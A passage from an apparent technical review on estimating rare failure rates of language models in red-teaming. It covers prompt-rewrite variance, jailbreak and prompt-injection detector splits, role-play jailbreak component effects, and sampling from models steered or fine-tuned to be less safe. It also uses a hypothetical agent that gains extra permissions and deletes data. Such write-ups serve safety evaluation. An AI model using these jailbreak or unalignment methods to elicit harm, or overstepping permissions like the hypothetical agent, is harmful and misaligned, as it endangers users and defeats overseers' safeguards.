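| Model | Original wording | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

If every original prompt had failed 1% of the time, about 63% of them would have produced at least one harmful output in 100 tries. Most must fail much less often than 1% of the time. The check confirms that wording matters a great deal, but it can't confirm that wording shifts failure rates by six or eight orders of magnitude.

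Some of the rewrites also changed the request slightly. One original prompt asked how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught, and its rewrite asked how to confront the neighbour and avoid detection. A model could reasonably treat the two differently, but a red team that relies on embeddings would still count them as close. Any difference in their failure rates would therefore add error to the team's estimate, even if the change in meaning explains it.

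A few bad wordings can also determine a request's average failure rate. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewrite. Even if the other 24 rewrites never failed, the average over all 25 would be 0.0076, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

### A predictable distribution of unpredictable prompts

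The same rewrites gave a much more encouraging result when Angell and colleagues treated them as a population. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to an evaluation set and let the other 70% stand in for prompts met in use. From the evaluation set they calculated $F(\tau)$, the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most some threshold τ. If *n* new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is

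$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 1% of prompts have a failure probability above 0.1, a batch of 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one such prompt. At several thresholds, the predictions from the evaluation set closely matched the results on the other 70% of prompts.

This result is compatible with the large variation between rewrites. If the failure probabilities were shuffled among the prompts at random, a prompt's neighbours would provide no information about its own probability. But a random sample of prompts would still show roughly what share have a high probability. If 1% of the values exceed the threshold, a sample of about 2,300 will typically estimate that share to within 0.2 percentage points. The prediction doesn't rely on the similarity premise, but it does require the test prompts to be a random sample of the prompts that will arrive in use.

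The formula is also least informative about the rarest failures. If no prompt in the evaluation set exceeds the threshold, it predicts that none ever will. But by the rule of three, finding none among 2,300 independent prompts is compatible with a true share as high as 0.13%. At that share, 5,400 new prompts would almost certainly include at least one that exceeds the threshold.

The random split made prediction easier than it would be in real use. Each request had 25 rewrites, and the chance that all of them would land on the same side was about one in 7,500. All 309 requests therefore almost certainly had rewrites on both sides, with an average of 7.5 in the evaluation set. Any subjects on which Phi-4 is unusually weak would have appeared on both sides in nearly the same proportions. The result supports predictions for new wordings of the same requests, but users will also make requests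 that nobody tested.

To test that case, a team could keep all rewrites of a request on the same side of the split. The evaluation set would still contain about 2,300 rewrites, drawn from about 93 requests. If rewrites of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 180 independent prompts after the usual correction for clusters. The typical error on a 1% share would grow from 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

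### Holding out requests and techniques

The right way to split the data depends on what the team wants to predict:

| Kept out of the training data | What the test prompts contain |
|---|---|
| Random prompts | Familiar requests and techniques |
| Whole requests | New requests with familiar techniques |
| Whole techniques | Familiar requests with new techniques |
| Both | New requests with new techniques |

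A random split is a fair test of filling gaps in a table whose rows and columns all have some results, but a poor test of predicting results for a new technique. *The Model's Tell* (2026) uses all four designs to test a detector of attempts to extract confidential text from a model. Its strictest test keeps both the confidential text and the style of attack out of the training data.

A large set of prompts may contain very few distinct requests to hold out for testing. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that the prompts in one published attack set shared the same request and differed mainly in the text added to it. The paper uses a rebuilt set with 850 distinct requests to test whether a detector works on other requests.

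How the data is split into training and test sets can greatly change a detector's measured accuracy. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material a model reads. The detector was 100% accurate on a random split, but 75.5% accurate when the test set consisted mostly of three attack types that were absent from training. The prompts came from shared templates, so the random split put nearly identical texts in the training and test sets.

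Not every method has this problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector still caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. The held-out families presumably shared features with the others that the detector could use. Both papers also test detectors, which only have to tell attacks from ordinary prompts. Predicting failures is harder because it requires telling which attacks will work.

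### Predicting which prompts will fail

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) combined 300 harmful requests with 35 attack techniques and recorded which prompts worked on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict success from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. The data had equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time. On a random split, the probes were right over 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

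Then they held out one of the ten most successful techniques at a time. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Mistral's model, which had little safety training, was an exception. A probe that does worse than guessing has learned a pattern that is reversed for the new technique. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. If so, two techniques can be similar in one of those features and still succeed on different prompts.

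Later work reports much better scores, but on less demanding tests. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) trained a probe that gave a successful jailbreak a higher score than an unsuccessful one about 97% of the time. Its 300 examples were 50 queries, each in a neutral state and five states based on personality traits. The test balanced successes and failures across its splits, but unless it also kept all six versions of each query in the same split, the probe could have done well partly by learning which queries tend to succeed.

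The closest published test of similarity smoothing on individual prompts is Broadwater and Broadwater's *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026). They sampled five outputs for each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test set, and then 150 outputs per prompt in a separate run. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts passed the five-output run, and 790 of those (16.0%) failed at least once in the 150-output run. With Gemma 3n E4B, 5,610 prompts passed and 214 of those (3.8%) later failed.

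The question was whether the short test's results for other prompts could pick out these hidden failures. To score a prompt, Broadwater and Broadwater used only prompts with a different underlying intent. They then checked how many hidden failures were in the top-ranked tenth, compared with a random tenth:

| Ranking method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82× | 1.64× |
| Share of the 20 nearest prompts that failed | 2.31× | 1.82× |
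| Similarity to the five nearest failing prompts | 2.40× | 1.68× |
| Trained model using embeddings and text features | 2.54× | 1.87× |

The second method, similarity smoothing with equal weights, did nearly as well as the trained model. Similarity between prompts therefore gives some information about failure, even when the prompts have different intents.

The trained model's scores give only limited information, though. For Qwen, 40.8% of the prompts in the model's top tenth failed in the long test, compared with 13.3% of the rest. That is a threefold difference, whereas failure probabilities can differ by factors of thousands. About three quarters of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater use the scores only to decide what to test next, not as estimates of failure probability. Their test also can't assess very rare failures, since a prompt that fails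 once in 10,000 outputs has only a 1.5% chance of failing in 150. The judge disagreed with a human labeller on 20% of 200 responses, so the ranking may partly predict the judge's mistakes.

Huang and colleagues predicted test-set averages better with failure profiles than with embeddings, but the profiles depend on finding earlier models that behave like the new one, and the method gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* found that harm categories with similar meanings tended to sort about 80 models in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.649. But harmless prompts predicted a model's attack success rate about as well as a typical harmful category did. The profiles therefore seem to reflect a model's general caution more than its weakness on a particular subject.

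A test can rank models accurately by failure rate without predicting the rates themselves. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) compared how often models from six families failed on plain harmful requests with how often they failed under a set of attacks. The two rates ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But most models failed on fewer than 5% of plain requests, and the relationship between the two rates was not linear.

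### Combining techniques

Similarity smoothing works especially poorly on prompts that combine familiar parts in a new way. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a block of instructions. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 harmful requests and four models.

Without the persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised the share of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. The interaction, meaning the joint effect beyond the sum of the separate ones, was 35.0 points. These figures imply that the scenario alone added 3.4 points and the instructions alone added 18.7, a sum of 22.1, while the two together added 57.1.

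With the persona present, the interaction was −9.2 points. The estimates also depend on how the researchers label doubtful answers, and the widest bounds include zero.

Whether parts do more together than separately can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose that plain requests drew harmful answers 10% of the time. Adding the separate effects on the log-odds scale would predict a rate of 36% for the combination, below the 67% implied by the measured increase. If the plain rate were 0.5%, the prediction would be 66%, above the implied 58%. The same changes in percentage points would therefore mean a positive interaction at the 10% plain rate and a negative one at 0.5%.

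Even small changes to a single technique can interact. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested an encoding attack on 100 requests, varying two numerical settings with six values each. On Mistral-7B, the best of the 36 combinations succeeded on 81% of requests and the average combination on 16%. For every request, at least one combination failed.

One version succeeded on 28% of requests. Changing one of its settings to any other tested value reduced the success rate to zero, while moving the other setting one step up or down reduced it to 24% or 17%. A team that had not tested this version would estimate its success rate as 0% from its neighbours along the first setting, but about 20% from its nearest neighbours along the second.

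## Estimating failure rates too small for neighbouring prompts to show

Even neighbours with exactly the same failure probability as a prompt are little help in estimating it if they were tested too few times to show any failures. Suppose a prompt has 20 such neighbours, and a team has sampled 100 outputs from each. If the failure probability is $10^{-4}$, all 2,000 outputs pass 82% of the time. If it is $10^{-9}$, they almost always pass. A clean result is only 1.2 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is very weak evidence that the rate is that low. Yet at a million uses a day, the higher rate means about 100 failures a day, and the lower rate means about one every three years.

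Counting failures can distinguish the two rates only with far more outputs. With 95% confidence, 30,000 outputs without a failure would rule out a rate of $10^{-4}$, but ruling out every rate above $10^{-9}$ would take 3 billion such outputs.

Researchers have developed three ways to get more information from a limited number of outputs. They can extrapolate from the prompts most likely to cause failures, sample from a version of the model that fails more often, or break a rare failure into a series of likelier steps. Each method relies on an assumption that they can't fully check against the test results.

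### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A tester can sometimes measure the probability of a failure without seeing it happen. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a given text. Jones and colleagues did this for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they wrote a short sentence that revealed a key fact and calculated how likely the model was to answer with exactly that sentence. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful generated 100,000 prompts per substance.

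They then converted each failure probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln f).$$

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, a probability of 1% has a score of −1.53, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1 through $f = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$, so extending a straight line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

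The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel shape. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above ψ, a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has

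$$S(\psi) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right).$$

For high scores the inner exponential is small, and $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ is close to ε when ε is small. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx \frac{\mu - \psi}{\beta} = b - a\psi,$$

with $a = 1/\beta$ and $b = \mu/\beta$. The same line describes the upper tail of any distribution whose maximum has this shape. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds:

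$$\psi_n = \frac{b + \ln n}{a}.$$

This example forecast uses invented numbers for 1,000 test prompts. The most dangerous prompt has a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, and the tenth most dangerous has $10^{-6}$. To keep the arithmetic short, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten.

| Share of prompts | Score | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
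| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.41 to the score. A batch of 100,000 new prompts would therefore have a 63% chance of containing at least one that fails more than 1.7% of the time, although no test prompt failed more than once in 10,000 outputs. The formula that Angell and colleagues applied to unseen rewrites would have given a probability of zero for this.

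The forecast is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. The last row would be 0.3% if the most dangerous prompt had a failure probability of $10^{-4.5}$, and 6.4% if it had $10^{-3.5}$. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

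| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Largest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a high threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but it comes mostly from a minority of bad forecasts. Of the forecasts of the largest failure probability, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the true values were tiny, and mistaking $10^{-20}$ for $10^{-23}$ makes no practical difference. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

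The log-normal method also underestimated the largest failure probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the highest scores, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. More data about ordinary prompts made the bell curve more precise but did not make its tail more accurate. For the share of prompts above a threshold, the log-normal error grew from 3.31 to 4.04 as the test set grew from 100 prompts to 1,000.

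A model can reveal the same fact in many wordings, so the probability of one fixed sentence is a lower bound on the failure probability and may be far below it. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of the largest failure probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

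Sampling, however, brings back the resolution problem. A prompt with no failures in 100 outputs has an estimated probability of zero and no finite score, so it can't be used in the fit, which needs about ten prompts with at least one failure each. When a substance had too few such prompts, the researchers sampled 500 outputs per prompt instead of 100.

The method also worked on ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, power-seeking. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Its advantage was much smaller on questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above one half, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

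All these tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand test prompts to a billion uses would require six, and the trend might not stay linear over that range. The forecasts also assume that new prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers who adapt to the model's answers violate this assumption.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

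Angell and colleagues estimate the failure probability of one known prompt by sampling from an altered version of the model that produces harm more often. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the original model answers with the text *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the altered version does. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*y*) changes nothing, so

$$f = \sum_y p(y)\,J(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,J(y).$$

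The last sum is the average of $J(y)\,p(y)/q(y)$ over outputs of the altered version. A tester can therefore draw *N* outputs from that version, give each the weight $w = p/q$, and calculate

$$\hat f = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,J(y_i).$$

Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, as long as the altered version can produce every harmful output that the original can.

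Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer once in a million outputs and the altered version gives it 10% of the time. The answer's weight is $10^{-6}/0.1$, or $10^{-5}$. In 500 outputs from the altered version, the answer will appear about 50 times, so the estimate will be about $50 \times 10^{-5}/500$, or one in a million. Sampling from the original would require about 3 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once.

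Angell and colleagues build the altered version by adjusting the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. A stronger adjustment produces more harm, but it makes the two models differ more, so the weights vary more. They limit this variation by mixing in some of the original model's token probabilities and by switching to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the strength, the mixture and the switching point with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

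The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. About 500 outputs were enough to estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$. The reduction was similar for flattery and made-up facts on harmless prompts.

The ordinary samples also give the figures for all five models on the 313 plain requests. These are the shares that drew at least one harmful output, though the judge may have raised some false alarms:

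| Model | One output, most likely tokens | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues also checked importance sampling against those 10,000 samples, leaving out the prompts for which they found no harm. The check therefore gives little evidence about how well the method estimates probabilities far below $10^{-4}$.

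### Failures that the altered model rarely produces

An altered model may give one kind of harmful answer often and another hardly ever. If the example included a second harmful answer, which the original model gave 9 times in a million and the altered model 10 times in a million, the true failure probability would rise to $10^{-5}$. But 99.5% of the time, 500 outputs from the altered model would not include the second answer, and the estimate would be about one in a million, ten times too low. The rest of the time, a single appearance with a weight of 0.9 would push the estimate to about 0.0018, 180 times too high. These errors would cancel out only when averaged over many sets of 500 outputs.

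Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for this problem. If *r* is the altered version's own failure probability, then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)}{f^2} = \frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first term is small when the altered version fails often. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different failures, and is zero if every harmful output becomes more likely by the same factor. In the example, with only the first harmful answer, the typical error is 13% of the true value. Adding the second harmful answer raises $\chi^2$ from zero to about 8,100 and the typical error to about 13 times the true value.

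A tester usually can't detect this from the sample. In the example, the harmful outputs that normally turn up all have the same weight, so the weights look perfectly stable. Yang and colleagues point out that a tester can't tell from the observed weights whether the altered version misses other failures, because the outputs missing from the sample are the ones with large weights.

Their own method trains the altered version by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, not the sampling weights above). It needs a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, rather than examples of the failure. If the failure is that an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command, which is necessary for the failure but not sufficient. A signal that is too narrow is worse than one that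 is too broad, because the altered version will rarely produce some of the failures, whereas a broad signal only wastes samples on harmless outputs. A penalty during training also makes the altered version less likely to produce mostly a few easy failures.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as $10^{-9}$, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. Once the method had been trained on GPT-2, 128 outputs per estimate were enough to get within a factor of about 16 in 95% of runs, averaged over events rarer than $10^{-7}$. That is accurate enough to distinguish $10^{-4}$ from $10^{-9}$. But a good signal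 is much easier to find for a particular token than for harmful advice, which can take many forms.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate from it instead of reweighting its outputs. They blend the two models' logits (the numbers a model converts into token probabilities), with λ as the original model's share. They found that once the failure rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as λ rises. They therefore measure the rate at values of λ where failures are common and extend the line to λ = 1, which is the original model.

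For example, if a prompt fails 10% of the time at λ = 0.6 and 1% of the time at λ = 0.7, each further step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, and the forecast for the original model (λ = 1) is $10^{-5}$. But with 100 outputs per blend, a rate of 1% is a single failure. If the true rate at λ = 0.7 were 3%, the forecast would be about $8 \times 10^{-4}$, 80 times higher. Measuring more blends makes the forecast less sensitive to this sampling error, but no amount of sampling corrects the forecast if the true curve isn't a straight line.

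They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests that had produced no failures in 100 outputs. The method had to distinguish requests that failed at least once in 100,000 outputs from those that never did. The blended models matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs. They also did better than plain importance sampling from the less safe version, which lacked the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to stabilise the weights. Like the test of choosing between two verbs, this one checks only the ranking, not the size of the estimates.

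### Breaking a failure into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting needs no altered model. It requires a score *s* that rises as an outcome gets closer to failure, with failure defined as reaching a threshold τ. The method sets intermediate levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = \tau$ and writes

$$\Pr(s \ge \tau) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\times\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

If there are nine levels and a tenth of the cases above each level reach the next, the product is $10^{-9}$. With 1,000 cases at each level, a tester examines 9,000 in all. If the cases at every level were independent, the typical error would be about 28%.

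The method starts with a set of random cases, discards those scoring below the first level and copies the survivors until the set is full again. It then makes random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that drops a copy below the level, and moves on to the next level. A simple "harmful" or "harmless" label doesn't work as the score because it doesn't show how close a harmless output was to being harmful.

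*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a problem from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The problem is to estimate how often a model picks one particular token when it is given random sequences of tokens and always picks the most likely next token. Only the inputs are random, whereas Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and sample the outputs.

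Wu and Hilton proposed two kinds of estimator. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how much the search favoured them. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the activations just before the model's final step. It splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand recorded activations give a million artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This is valid if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. For instance, both may tend to be extreme on the same inputs, and recombining them removes that dependence.

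Parulekar and Liu also use the activations, but they fit a probability distribution to them and apply splitting to that distribution. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. They chose a heavy-tailed distribution because a normal distribution typically gave about five times the loss in tuning.

They tested the estimators on models of one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more from token to token. The reference values were uncertain too, since even 4.3 billion random inputs produce an event with probability $10^{-9}$ only about four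 times.

The results come from tests very different from measuring harmful answers to realistic prompts. Parulekar and Liu also warn that the activations their method reaches may not correspond to any real text. If so, part of the estimated probability comes from events that can't happen.

### Splitting and editing outputs

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to a model's unfinished answers. The method starts many answers to one prompt, pauses at intervals, and groups the answers by the model's internal activations, which carry some information about how an answer will turn out. It then gives each group about the same number of copies and divides the group's total weight among them.

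Suppose that 98 of 100 unfinished answers are heading for a refusal and two have started to comply. Each group gets 50 copies. The complying copies share a total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five of them end in harm, the estimate is 0.002, whereas the smallest positive estimate from 100 ordinary outputs is 0.01. The 50 complying copies come from only two beginnings, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent answers would.

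Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise. They report that splitting was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on several safety tasks. Because every token comes from the original model, a team that changes its definition of harm can reuse the same outputs, whereas a model altered to produce one kind of harm might rarely produce another. Splitting can still return zero if no sampled answer starts down a path that leads to harm.

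In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) edit finished answers instead. Their method cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme scores. A later calculation corrects for this bias. They tested the method on a small model trained to write children's stories, looking for text that was unusually hard to read. With about the same number of generated tokens, it estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. Some of the hardest text to read was a single syllable repeated dozens of times, to which the model assigned a fairly high probability.

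Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the rarest estimates by nearly their full size, so Dorman and colleagues trust these estimates only to the right order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues tried the editing method on their own events and found no occurrences of events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. They suggest that small edits seldom lead from ordinary text to an isolated kind of failure.

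### The cost of an underestimate

In Parulekar and Liu's tests, whether splitting or QLD did better depended on how the researchers scored errors. Ordinary squared error is useless here because the safest strategy would be to answer zero every time. If the true probability is $10^{-8}$, an estimate of zero has a squared error of $10^{-16}$, while an estimate ten times too high has a squared error about 80 times larger.

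Parulekar and Liu propose a family of penalties for an estimate $\hat f$ of a true probability *f*:

$$B(f, \hat f) = \int_f^{\hat f} \frac{t-f}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The denominator is smallest near zero, so errors that push the estimate towards zero cost more, and a larger α increases the difference. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Leaving ε out, and scaling the result so that the same relative error costs the same at every rarity, gives simple formulas for two values of α:

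$$\alpha = 1.5:\quad 2\sqrt{\hat f/f} + 2\sqrt{f/\hat f} - 4, \qquad\qquad \alpha = 2:\quad \frac{f}{\hat f} - \ln\frac{f}{\hat f} - 1.$$

At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low incurs the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used, the low estimate incurs 4.8 times the loss of the high one. For errors of a factor of 100, the low estimate incurs 26 times the loss.

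Take two invented estimators. Half of A's estimates are ten times too low and half are ten times too high, while B's estimates are always 30 times too high:

| Average penalty | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in orders of magnitude | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| α = 2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

A is better on the first two measures and B on the third. The experiments showed the same pattern. At α = 1.5, splitting did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better because its estimates were usually too high.

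Both penalties are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster who knew the true probability would do best by reporting it, but they rank imperfect estimators differently. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer QLD's bias, since an underestimate by a factor of ten means ten times as many failures as planned. A team deciding which of many possible failures to investigate first could waste a lot of effort on overestimates. Choosing the penalty before comparing estimators prevents the team from picking whichever one favours its own method.

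Without ε, a single estimate of zero makes the average penalty infinite for either value of α. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each estimator's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. The penalty with ε uses the true probabilities only for scoring.

### New prompts and new outputs

The methods differ in what they hold fixed and in how much access to the model they require:

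| Method | Access required | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or outputs alone with more sampling | New prompts from the same source |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | New outputs to a known prompt |
| Blended logits (Pernice and Aranguri) | Logits of the model and a less safe version | New outputs to a known prompt |
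| Splitting of unfinished answers (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activations | New outputs to a known prompt |
| Editing of answers (Dorman and colleagues) | Outputs, and the ability to continue a partial answer | New outputs to a known prompt |
| Splitting and QLD on activations (Parulekar and Liu; Wu and Hilton) | Internal activations | New random inputs, with one fixed output for each |

An outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read the replies cannot use most of these methods. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) designed a form of splitting for this situation in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They use a second language model to define a distribution of prompts, then move in steps towards prompts that draw more severe behaviour. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet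 4.6, consume excessive resources. The estimate covers new prompts, but these come from an artificial distribution, so an event that is one in a million there could be much more or less common among real users.

A team with full access to the model can combine methods. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure each test prompt's failure probability, then extrapolating to new prompts as Jones and colleagues do. The extrapolation would then use the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. But errors in the measurements carry over to the extrapolation. If sampling from the altered model misses a kind of failure that matters for the riskiest prompts, the whole line will be too low.

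Importance sampling can also supply the nonzero failure estimates that similarity smoothing needs from neighbouring prompts. Where 100 ordinary outputs per neighbour contained no failures, reweighted outputs might show that the neighbours fail about once in ten million times. That would satisfy the resolution premise for those neighbours, but it would not make them better guides to the untested prompt, whose failure probability could still be thousands of times higher because of a change in wording.

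## What happens when red-teamers choose the test prompts

A red-teamer usually sends a prompt because it looks likely to work, then chooses the next one based on the response. This violates the sampling premise. The results can still be valid for the prompts tested, but a failure rate calculated from them can be far too high or too low, depending on how the team chose its prompts, when it stopped and what it recorded.

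### Testing risky prompts more often than users send them

Suppose that 0.1% of the prompts a model receives are of a risky kind that fails 2% of the time, and that all other prompts fail once in 100,000 times. The true failure rate is

$$0.001 \times 0.02 + 0.999 \times 10^{-5} \approx 3 \times 10^{-5}.$$

A red team that draws 90% of its prompts from the risky kind will see, on average,

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 10^{-5} \approx 0.018.$$

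That is 1.8%, about 600 times the true rate. The error comes only from the mix of prompts. The individual results are still valid, because a prompt's failure probability *f*(*x*) doesn't depend on how often the team sends it.

A team that knows the mix can correct for it. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability with which the team drew prompt *x*, and *P*(*x*) its probability in use. The corrected estimate weights each result by the ratio of the two:

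$$\hat R = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,J(y_i).$$

This weighting is importance sampling again, applied to prompts instead of outputs. In the example, each risky prompt gets a weight of 0.001/0.9, or about 0.001, and each ordinary prompt gets 0.999/0.1, or about 10. The weighted estimate is right on average.

The estimate from a single test can still be far from the true rate. If the team sends 10,000 prompts and takes one output from each, the 9,000 risky prompts will produce about 180 failures. In 99% of such tests, the 1,000 ordinary prompts will produce no failures, and the estimate will be about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a third too low. In the remaining 1%, an ordinary prompt fails, and its large weight raises the estimate to about $10^{-3}$, more than 30 times the true rate.

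The typical error depends on how the team divides its 10,000 prompts:

| Share drawn from the risky kind | Typical error, as a multiple of the true rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 0.1%, as in use | 1.8 |
| 4.2%, the best choice | 1.1 |

When 90% of the test prompts are adversarial, the weighted estimate is less precise than one from a plain random sample, because the team has tested too few ordinary prompts, which cause a third of all failures in use. Moderate over-sampling of adversarial prompts does improve precision, and their best share of the test set is 42 times their share in use.

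Weighting cannot correct for prompts that the team would never have drawn. If *Q*(*x*) is zero, the ratio is undefined and the test gives no information about *f*(*x*). Kaur describes the extreme case, in which every failure lies in a region that testers almost never reach but users almost always do. A test that finds no failures then puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, however many prompts it contains.

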